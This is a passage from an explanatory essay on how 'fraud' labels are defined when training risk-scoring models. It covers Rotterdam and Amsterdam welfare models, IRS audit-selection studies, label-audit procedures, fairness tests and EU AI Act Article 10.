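It would be easy to blame the subjective label for all of this, but the excess of flags has a more ordinary explanation. A model learns how common the label is in its training data, and its scores will be too high if the label is much rarer among new cases. The correction uses odds, which are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". If only the share of "yes" cases has changed, and the two kinds of case otherwise look the same as before, then

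correct odds = odds from the score × (odds of "yes" among new cases / odds of "yes" in training)

An application with a score of 0.56, exactly at the city's threshold, has odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. If half of the training cases were worth investigating but only 7% of new applications are, the correct odds are 1.27 × (0.07/0.93) / (0.50/0.50), or about 0.096, which is a probability of 9%. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag only applications with at least a 56% chance of being worth investigating.

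The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, so the true share could be higher or lower. But the calculation supports Lighthouse Reports' view that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have solved this part of the problem. The city would have had the same difficulty even with a perfectly objective label, such as an arithmetic error on the form.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of wrong flags, but not necessarily by the same proportion in each group. The city had chosen its weights to suit one set of applications, and those weights may have overcorrected on a different set. Chance could also have contributed, since the pilot had fewer than 1,600 applications.

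The label may have played a part too. If enforcement staff in 2023 disagreed with the staff who produced the training labels about what was worth investigating, the model would have looked worse even though it hadn't changed. Staff may also have cleared some groups more readily than others, which would directly affect the measured bias. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities. To find out, the city could have asked two officers to judge the same applications independently, without seeing the model's advice, and compared both judgements with the results of full investigations.

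So the label probably wasn't the main reason Smart Check flagged too many people. It would have mattered more if the pilot had gone well. The city would then have had a fair and efficient way to predict which applications its officers wanted to investigate, but it still wouldn't have known how many of the people it flagged had made a mistake and how many had lied.

### Fraud labels outside the welfare office

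Other industries also label fraud by what an institution or a customer did about it. Banks often learn of card fraud from a chargeback, which reverses a payment after the cardholder disputes it. A cardholder who forgot about a purchase, or who lies to get the money back, produces the same record as one whose card was stolen. If nobody notices a small theft, there is no chargeback.

For fraud against Medicare, the American health programme for older people, developers can use the government's list of doctors and companies barred from federal health programmes as labels. But a doctor can be on the list for losing a medical licence without having sent a false bill, and someone who sends false bills and is never caught won't be on it. Researchers who study accounting fraud have a similar choice between companies that corrected their published accounts, some of which made honest mistakes, and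 companies that a regulator punished, which are only those it chose to pursue. Switching from corrections to punishments involves the same trade-off as switching from *any overpayment* to *proven intent*.

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has records from both random reviews and criminal investigations for the same benefits. The random reviews can find fraud that nobody had previously suspected, but a reviewer's suspicion is enough to classify a case as fraud. Criminal investigations require proof, but they often start from a tip or a risk indicator and cover only the cases that someone selected. DWP warns against comparing the two sets of figures directly. A model trained on convictions would have more reliable evidence of intent for each positive case, but its labels would cover only the cases selected for investigation.

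### An overpayment model under its own name

Rotterdam's best defence is that the model was meant to find wrong payments and that "fraud" was an unfortunate name for this task. The city told Lighthouse Reports that people on welfare must report changes in their lives, and that it wanted to discover those changes quickly so that nobody received too much or too little for long. This is a reasonable aim, because someone overpaid by £50 a month owes £50 if the office notices after one month and £1,200 if it notices after two years. Amsterdam likewise expected Smart Check to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

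A committee convened by the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit largely accepted this defence, with strict conditions. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), the committee points out that re-examining someone's benefit is formally not a fraud investigation, which requires concrete evidence and follows a separate procedure. But the people invited often experience it as an accusation. The committee considers profiling less risky when it is meant to help people correct their claims, and would then allow some selection criteria that it rejects for strict checks. A city might reasonably use poor literacy to decide who gets a call offering help with a form, but using it to decide whose home to search is much harder to defend, even if the model and the score are the same.

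The committee also wants cities to go beyond a friendlier description by making help easy to get, training their staff differently and treating a mistake first as a failure of the system. Rotterdam said that it also wanted to find people who received too little, but its pilot counted an investigation as a hit only if it led the city to end a benefit or reclaim money, so finding someone underpaid would have counted as a miss. A model for correcting payments would need labels for underpayments and for the office's own mistakes. These are not rare, since DWP underpaid claimants by about £1.2 billion through official error in 2025–26. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare and had not applied.

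A city may also lack the power to treat mistakes leniently. An Amsterdam spokesperson said that the national welfare system "obliges municipalities to punish". Under such a law, even an accurately named overpayment score can lead to a penalty for someone who misread a form. French law recognises a right to make an administrative mistake in good faith, which makes it easier to separate correcting an error from punishing it. Campaigners in France were still taking the national welfare authority to court in 2025 over an algorithm that they say discriminates against poor and disabled people.

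Some opponents would object to risk profiling even if the label were accurate and the law lenient. Amnesty International (2026) sets out scientific and legal arguments for challenging risk profiling by governments in high-risk areas. The Staatscommissie, a Dutch state commission, wants public bodies' use of profiling to be questioned because of the risk of discrimination, though it also thinks data collection can work in people's favour. Their concern is partly with the selection itself, because a person who belongs to a group with many overpayments will face more checks than others, however careful that person has been and whatever the city calls the score.

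The defence seems sound for a model that leads only to an offer of help or a request to confirm details. It weakens as the consequences become more serious, and accuracy also matters more. In Rotterdam's pilot, about 60 of every 100 high-scoring people had nothing for the city to stop or reclaim. A city could apologise to those 60 people for an unnecessary phone call, but it would struggle to justify searching their laundry.

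## What audits can show about label definitions

An audit is a review of a model by people who did not build it, such as journalists, academics or a regulator. How much they can find out about a label depends mainly on what they can get access to. For example, Lighthouse Reports obtained the code of Rotterdam's welfare model but not its labels, so it could describe who got high scores but not how many of the recorded violations were honest mistakes.

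### What each kind of access can answer

| What the auditor sees | Question about the label it can answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and decisions | Do high scores go with an outcome that the auditor can observe separately? | What the label recorded |
| Model and code | Which recorded field did the developer use as the target, and which inputs predict it? | How staff filled in that field |
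| Labels, case files and the written rule | Does the rule fit the category's name, and do the labels follow the rule? | Whether other people would apply the rule in the same way |
| A sample that a second team has labelled | Do the labels depend on who reads the files? | Facts missing from the files |
| Random checks of unflagged cases | How many members of the category have no label? | Which definition to use |

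An auditor who has only scores can compare them with outcomes from another source, as ProPublica did with COMPAS scores and arrest records. An auditor who can also submit invented cases may be able to work out the rule used to assign the labels, if it is simple. If the benefits office's "serious case" score jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1 when the overpayment passes £3,000, the labels were probably based on a £3,000 cut-off. Labels based on investigators' judgement would rarely produce such a jump.

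An auditor who has the labels, files and written rule can check whether the office follows its own definition. If the rule requires evidence that the claimant knew about the duty to report, and 60 of 200 files labelled "fraud" contain none, the auditor can report those 60 labels as errors without taking a view on what fraud is. Labels from a second team add evidence about reliability, but both teams can be wrong about a claimant if the file doesn't mention a second bank account.

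To estimate how many people the office missed, the auditor has to check cases that nobody flagged, because reviewing the flagged cases can't show this. Suppose the office opened 1,000 of 10,000 late reports and entered "no fraud" for the other 9,000. The auditor investigates 300 of those 9,000 at random and finds that 12 claimants (4%) hid income. The best estimate is that the office missed 360 people, though allowing for sampling error, the number is probably between about 200 and 600.

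### Fairness tests against a wrong label

Many fairness audits use only scores, labels and each person's group. The auditor compares error rates or calibration between groups and treats the labels as correct.

Suppose the office's model covers two groups of 1,000 claimants each, and the office has labelled every overpayment "fraud". In each group, 200 claimants have the label, and the model flags 160 of them and 80 of the other 800. A thorough investigation then finds that 150 of the labelled claimants in group A hid income on purpose, but only 50 of those in group B did. The other labelled claimants made mistakes. No unlabelled claimant hid income, and the model flagged labelled claimants at the same rate whether they had hidden income or made a mistake.

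| Measure | Fraud = the label (A / B) | Fraud = hid income on purpose (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud cases that the model flags | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% |
| Other claimants that the model flags | 10% / 10% | 14% / 21% |
| Flagged claimants who are fraud cases | 67% / 67% | 50% / 17% |

An auditor who uses the label will find no difference between the groups on any of the three measures and pass the model. Yet flagged claimants in group B are only a third as likely to have hidden income as those in group A. The health model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have passed a similar calibration test, because its cost predictions were accurate for both Black and White patients.

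### A procedure for auditing a label

An auditor with full access could proceed in six steps.

1. *Obtain the rule.* The auditor collects the written definition, the instructions to staff and any later changes, and compares them with the name that users see. If nobody wrote a rule down, the auditor interviews the people who assigned the labels.
2. *Have a second team label a sample blind.* The team sees neither the original labels nor the scores. The sample should include clear cases of both kinds and borderline ones, as Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, recommend for testing measures of social concepts. Half of the team could use the office's rule and the other half only the word "fraud". If only the first half reproduces the office's labels, the rule probably departs from what people ordinarily mean by the word.
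3. *Compare the labels with an independent measure*, such as payroll records from employers. The comparison has to allow for unreliability, because random errors in either measure lower the correlation. The highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If these are 0.64 and 0.81, the limit is 0.72, so a correlation of 0.60 is better evidence than it looks.
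4. *Check a random sample of cases*, including ones that nobody flagged or investigated.
5. *Retrain the model under rival definitions*, with the same inputs, algorithm and cases. The auditor should also retrain it several times under the original definition, since some people will move in and out of the top group by chance.
6. *Report who changes category*, with numbers and a description of the people affected.

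Suppose the office can open 500 files. Retraining on the same labels replaces about 40 of the 500 claimants, but switching from *any overpayment* to *proven intent* replaces 310. The auditor's report might then contain this invented table:

| Selected under | Claimants | Self-employed | Had asked for help with the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both definitions | 190 | 30% | 25% |
| *Any overpayment* only | 310 | 12% | 48% |
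| *Proven intent* only | 310 | 45% | 9% |

The managers could see from this that the wider definition would shift many investigations from self-employed people to people who had asked for help.

Outsiders can rarely carry out the whole procedure. A journalist can't demand a claimant's bank statements, so random checks usually need the organisation's cooperation or a legal power to investigate. These checks also impose an investigation on people nobody suspects.

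### Random tax audits and two choices of target

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses most of its audits based on a risk score or some other sign of a problem, but its National Research Program also audits a random sample of returns almost line by line. Two teams of researchers used nearly 72,000 of these random audits, from 2010 to 2014, to find out whom a model would select for audit under different targets.

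*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) compared predicting whether a taxpayer had understated the tax due by more than $200 with predicting the amount understated. The choice of target matters because the most likely errors need not be the largest. Someone with a 95% chance of owing another $1,000 owes $950 on average, while someone with a 40% chance of owing another $20,000 owes $8,000. A model that predicts the first target will rank the first person higher, and a model that predicts amounts will rank the second person higher.

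The researchers trained models on three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. Each model selected the top 0.644% of taxpayers, the average audit rate at the time, or about 1.1 million a year. The table compares some of the results with a perfect selection, made by someone who knows exactly what everyone owes.

| Selection method | Unreported tax found ($ billion) | Tax audits that found no more than $200 | Overlap with perfect selection |
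|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect selection | 29.4 | 0% | 100% |
| Simple linear model, predicting whether | 6.1 | 12.8% | 9% |
| Random forest, predicting whether | 3.1 | 3.5% | 0% |
| The same, with equal error rates across income groups as a training goal | 0.5 | 13.6% | 4% |
| Random forest, predicting how much | 10.2 | 23.3% | 23% |

The IRS has historically used something closer to a linear model than to a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can learn more complicated patterns. The forest was much better at finding people who had understated their tax by more than $200, but it found half as much money as the linear model. It selected nobody from the highest-earning fifth, although understatements were more common and larger at high incomes. Black and colleagues suggest that errors by people with lower incomes are easier to predict. When the forest predicted the amount understated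 instead of whether it exceeded $200, audits shifted towards high earners.

They also tried three standard fairness constraints on the model that predicted whether people had understated their tax. With these constraints, the model found between $0.5 billion and $2.8 billion in understated tax, down from $3.1 billion, and still selected too few of the highest earners. The constraints changed who was selected but did not change the target, so understating tax by $250 still counted as much as understating it by $250,000.

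Predicting amounts has its own drawbacks. Almost a quarter of the selected taxpayers owed little or nothing more, compared with 3.5% when the forest predicted whether taxpayers owed more than that. The tax audits would have cost about $500 million, while Black and colleagues put the IRS's average spending at $125 million. If the agency had worked down each list until it had spent $125 million, it would have found $2.2 billion with the model that predicted amounts and $3.7 billion with the other model. Ranking people by expected tax per dollar of audit cost would have found far more with either target, but almost everyone selected would have had a lower income.

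Tax audits of people with lower incomes are cheap partly because the IRS often conducts them by post and treats a failure to reply as an admission of non-compliance. Black and colleagues cite a study of postal audits in which up to 75% of people were counted as non-compliant because they didn't reply, their reply was insufficient or the letter couldn't be delivered. A model trained on these results would partly learn to predict who doesn't answer letters. The financial case for concentrating on low incomes is also disputed. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an extra dollar spent on audits yields more than $12 from people in the top tenth of incomes and $5 from those below the median. It uses comprehensive internal accounts, while Black and colleagues counted only examiners' time as a cost.

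### The same claimants under a different target

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The agency doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low-income workers.

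According to public documents, the agency's main programme for selecting EITC claimants to audit looked for overclaiming of refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. Elzayn and colleagues simulated audit selection with that target and compared it with selection based on all underreported tax, keeping the overall audit rate at 1.45% of claimants.

| How the agency selects EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
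|---|---|---|
| Actual selection for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| By predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| By true overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| By predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| By true total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reversed the disparity. Large overclaims usually involved a child who didn't qualify, and such errors were more common among Black claimants. One likely reason is that people generally can't claim the child of a partner they live with but haven't married, even if they help support the child. The largest amounts of total underreported tax came mostly from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and they were disproportionately not Black.

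The rows with true amounts show the results of the Oracle Test for each target. A model that predicted overclaimed credits perfectly would still select Black claimants at almost twice the rate of others, so better predictions alone could not remove the disparity. The actual model's errors seem to have made the disparity worse. For example, the agency uses birth certificates to check who may claim a child, and the father's details were missing more often for children whom Black taxpayers claimed.

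Black and colleagues changed the label from whether people had underpaid to how much, while Elzayn and colleagues changed which kinds of underpayment counted. Evidence from Elzayn and colleagues suggests that the racial gap did not come from predicting how much people overclaimed instead of whether they did. Neither study measured intent, so their labels treat an honest mistake the same as deliberate evasion of the same size. Random selection also doesn't help when examiners can't detect the underpayment, and Black and colleagues note that the random tax audits underestimate evasion by high earners.

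Elzayn and colleagues think the IRS should consider giving more weight to total underreported tax. Doing so would raise the share of selected claimants with substantial business income from 3% to 93%, and their returns cost about $370 each to examine, compared with $23 for others. The extra tax found would exceed the extra cost, but the agency would probably have to examine fewer claimants with its existing staff.

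The IRS later confirmed the racial disparity, according to the technology news site FedScoop. In 2024 GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said the IRS needed more performance measures to review its automated selection. By May 2025 the IRS was testing two new selection models and examining fewer Earned Income Tax Credit claims. But TIGTA, the Treasury's watchdog for the IRS, found in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the IRS had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity and that there were no results yet.

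More expensive tax audits have since become harder to staff. CBS News reports in *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* that collections from tax audits fell by $3.5 billion in fiscal 2025, as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other employees. The IRS also has many other models to review. In *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, Cohn (2026) describes a September report of hundreds of AI uses at the agency, some of which the IRS had not yet assessed for risk.

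### What reviewers found in published papers

Reviewers who have only a published paper can still compare the label with the stated goal. Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, in *Burying the Lead*, did this for ten papers, published between January 2023 and June 2024, about tools that use the text of health records to support doctors' decisions. For each tool they identified the clinical goal, worked out what an ideal label would record and who should assign it, and compared this with the label the developers had used. Three of the ten labels did not fit the goal:

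- A tool for referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists was meant to apply the hospital's priority criteria, but it learned from past decisions that didn't always follow them.
- A tool for detecting depression in cancer patients was meant to help because doctors were missing cases. Patients whose depression doctors had missed carried the label "no depression".
- A tool for choosing the best treatment for lower back pain learned which treatment patients had been referred to. The data didn't show whether the treatment had worked.

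The developers discussed these problems in their papers. They continued because the tools could still serve other goals, such as saving time or testing whether a new source of data improved predictions. The summaries were less clear. The abstract of the back-pain paper, for example, refers to "suggesting optimal treatments", so a hospital manager who read only the abstract would wrongly think the tool could do this.

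Kernahan and colleagues found target variable construct invalidity in three of ten papers, but ten papers are too few to estimate how common the problem is. They also lacked full access to the datasets, so they classed the other seven papers as "no target variable construct invalidity observed" rather than calling their labels valid.

Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that propose computational measures of social concepts such as bias. They coded how fully each paper supported its measure.

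| Kind of evidence | Yes | Partial | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the concept | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Plausibility and coverage | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| Reliability | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Agreement with an independent measure | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Separation from other concepts | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Prediction of an outside outcome | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Control of confounding factors | 0 | 14 | 3 |

Most papers showed that their measure was reliable, but none fully showed that it wasn't measuring something else, such as topic or writing style. This review covers measures computed from text, not training labels. No second person coded the papers independently, so a stricter or more lenient reader might move papers between "partial" and the other columns.

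Their worked example shows that evidence of separation can be hard to interpret. They built a score for gratitude in short comments and found that features meant to capture a comment's topic explained about 78% of the variation in the score. They treat this as a sign that the score reflects topic. But those features came from the words in the comments, and people usually express gratitude with words such as "thanks", so the features may also capture gratitude itself. An auditor who finds that undeclared bank accounts predict a fraud label would face the same problem, because those accounts may be part of what the label should detect.

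### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to address the meaning of the data they use. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, their data practices must cover labelling and "the formulation of assumptions", in particular about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose.

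The benefits office's model would probably fall under this rule. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance classes a system as high-risk if it flags benefit applications for investigation because of possible irregularities, inaccuracies or signs of fraud. The rule does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, as the law firm Cooley explains. The new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as public benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

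An auditor could use Article 10 to ask the office what "fraud" stands for in its data and why overpayments are a suitable measure of it. But the article doesn't specify which definition of fraud an office should choose, and the requirement about errors doesn't help with that choice, because what counts as an error depends on the definition.

### Facts, purposes and values

An audit can change people's minds about a definition when their reasons depend on facts. Suppose one manager counts a claimant's unopened letters as fraud because they believe claimants leave letters unopened to keep the money. If an auditor interviews 40 of these claimants and finds that most were ill or couldn't read the letters, the manager may give up the definition. But another manager may think that anyone who takes public money has a duty to open the letters, whatever their circumstances, and so can accept all the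 auditor's findings and still count unopened letters as fraud.

Audits can settle such disputes when people agree on what the label is meant to achieve. After Obermeyer and colleagues published their results, the manufacturer worked with them on a better label. Everyone involved could agree that the programme should help patients who needed extra care, so evidence that cost was a poor measure of need was a good reason to change the label. There is less agreement about what tax audits should achieve. Predicting how much people underpaid finds more money, while predicting whether they underpaid disturbs fewer people who owe nothing. A government that mainly wants to protect its credit programmes from false claims has a reason to target overclaimed credits, even if it collects less tax. The tax-audit studies show how much each choice sacrifices one aim for another, but not which trade-off a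 government should make.

The result also depends on the auditor's judgement about which rival definitions to test. An auditor who compares only *any overpayment* and *proven intent* will not find out what happens if the office counts reckless disregard of the rules. Asking claimants, caseworkers and prosecutors to propose definitions would make such an omission less likely, but would probably also add to the disagreement.

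After the audit, someone with authority still has to choose the label definition. Congress sets the eligibility rules for the credits, but Elzayn and colleagues point out that it doesn't require the IRS to pursue overclaimed credits ahead of other underreported tax. IRS officials can therefore change that priority and can be asked to defend it.
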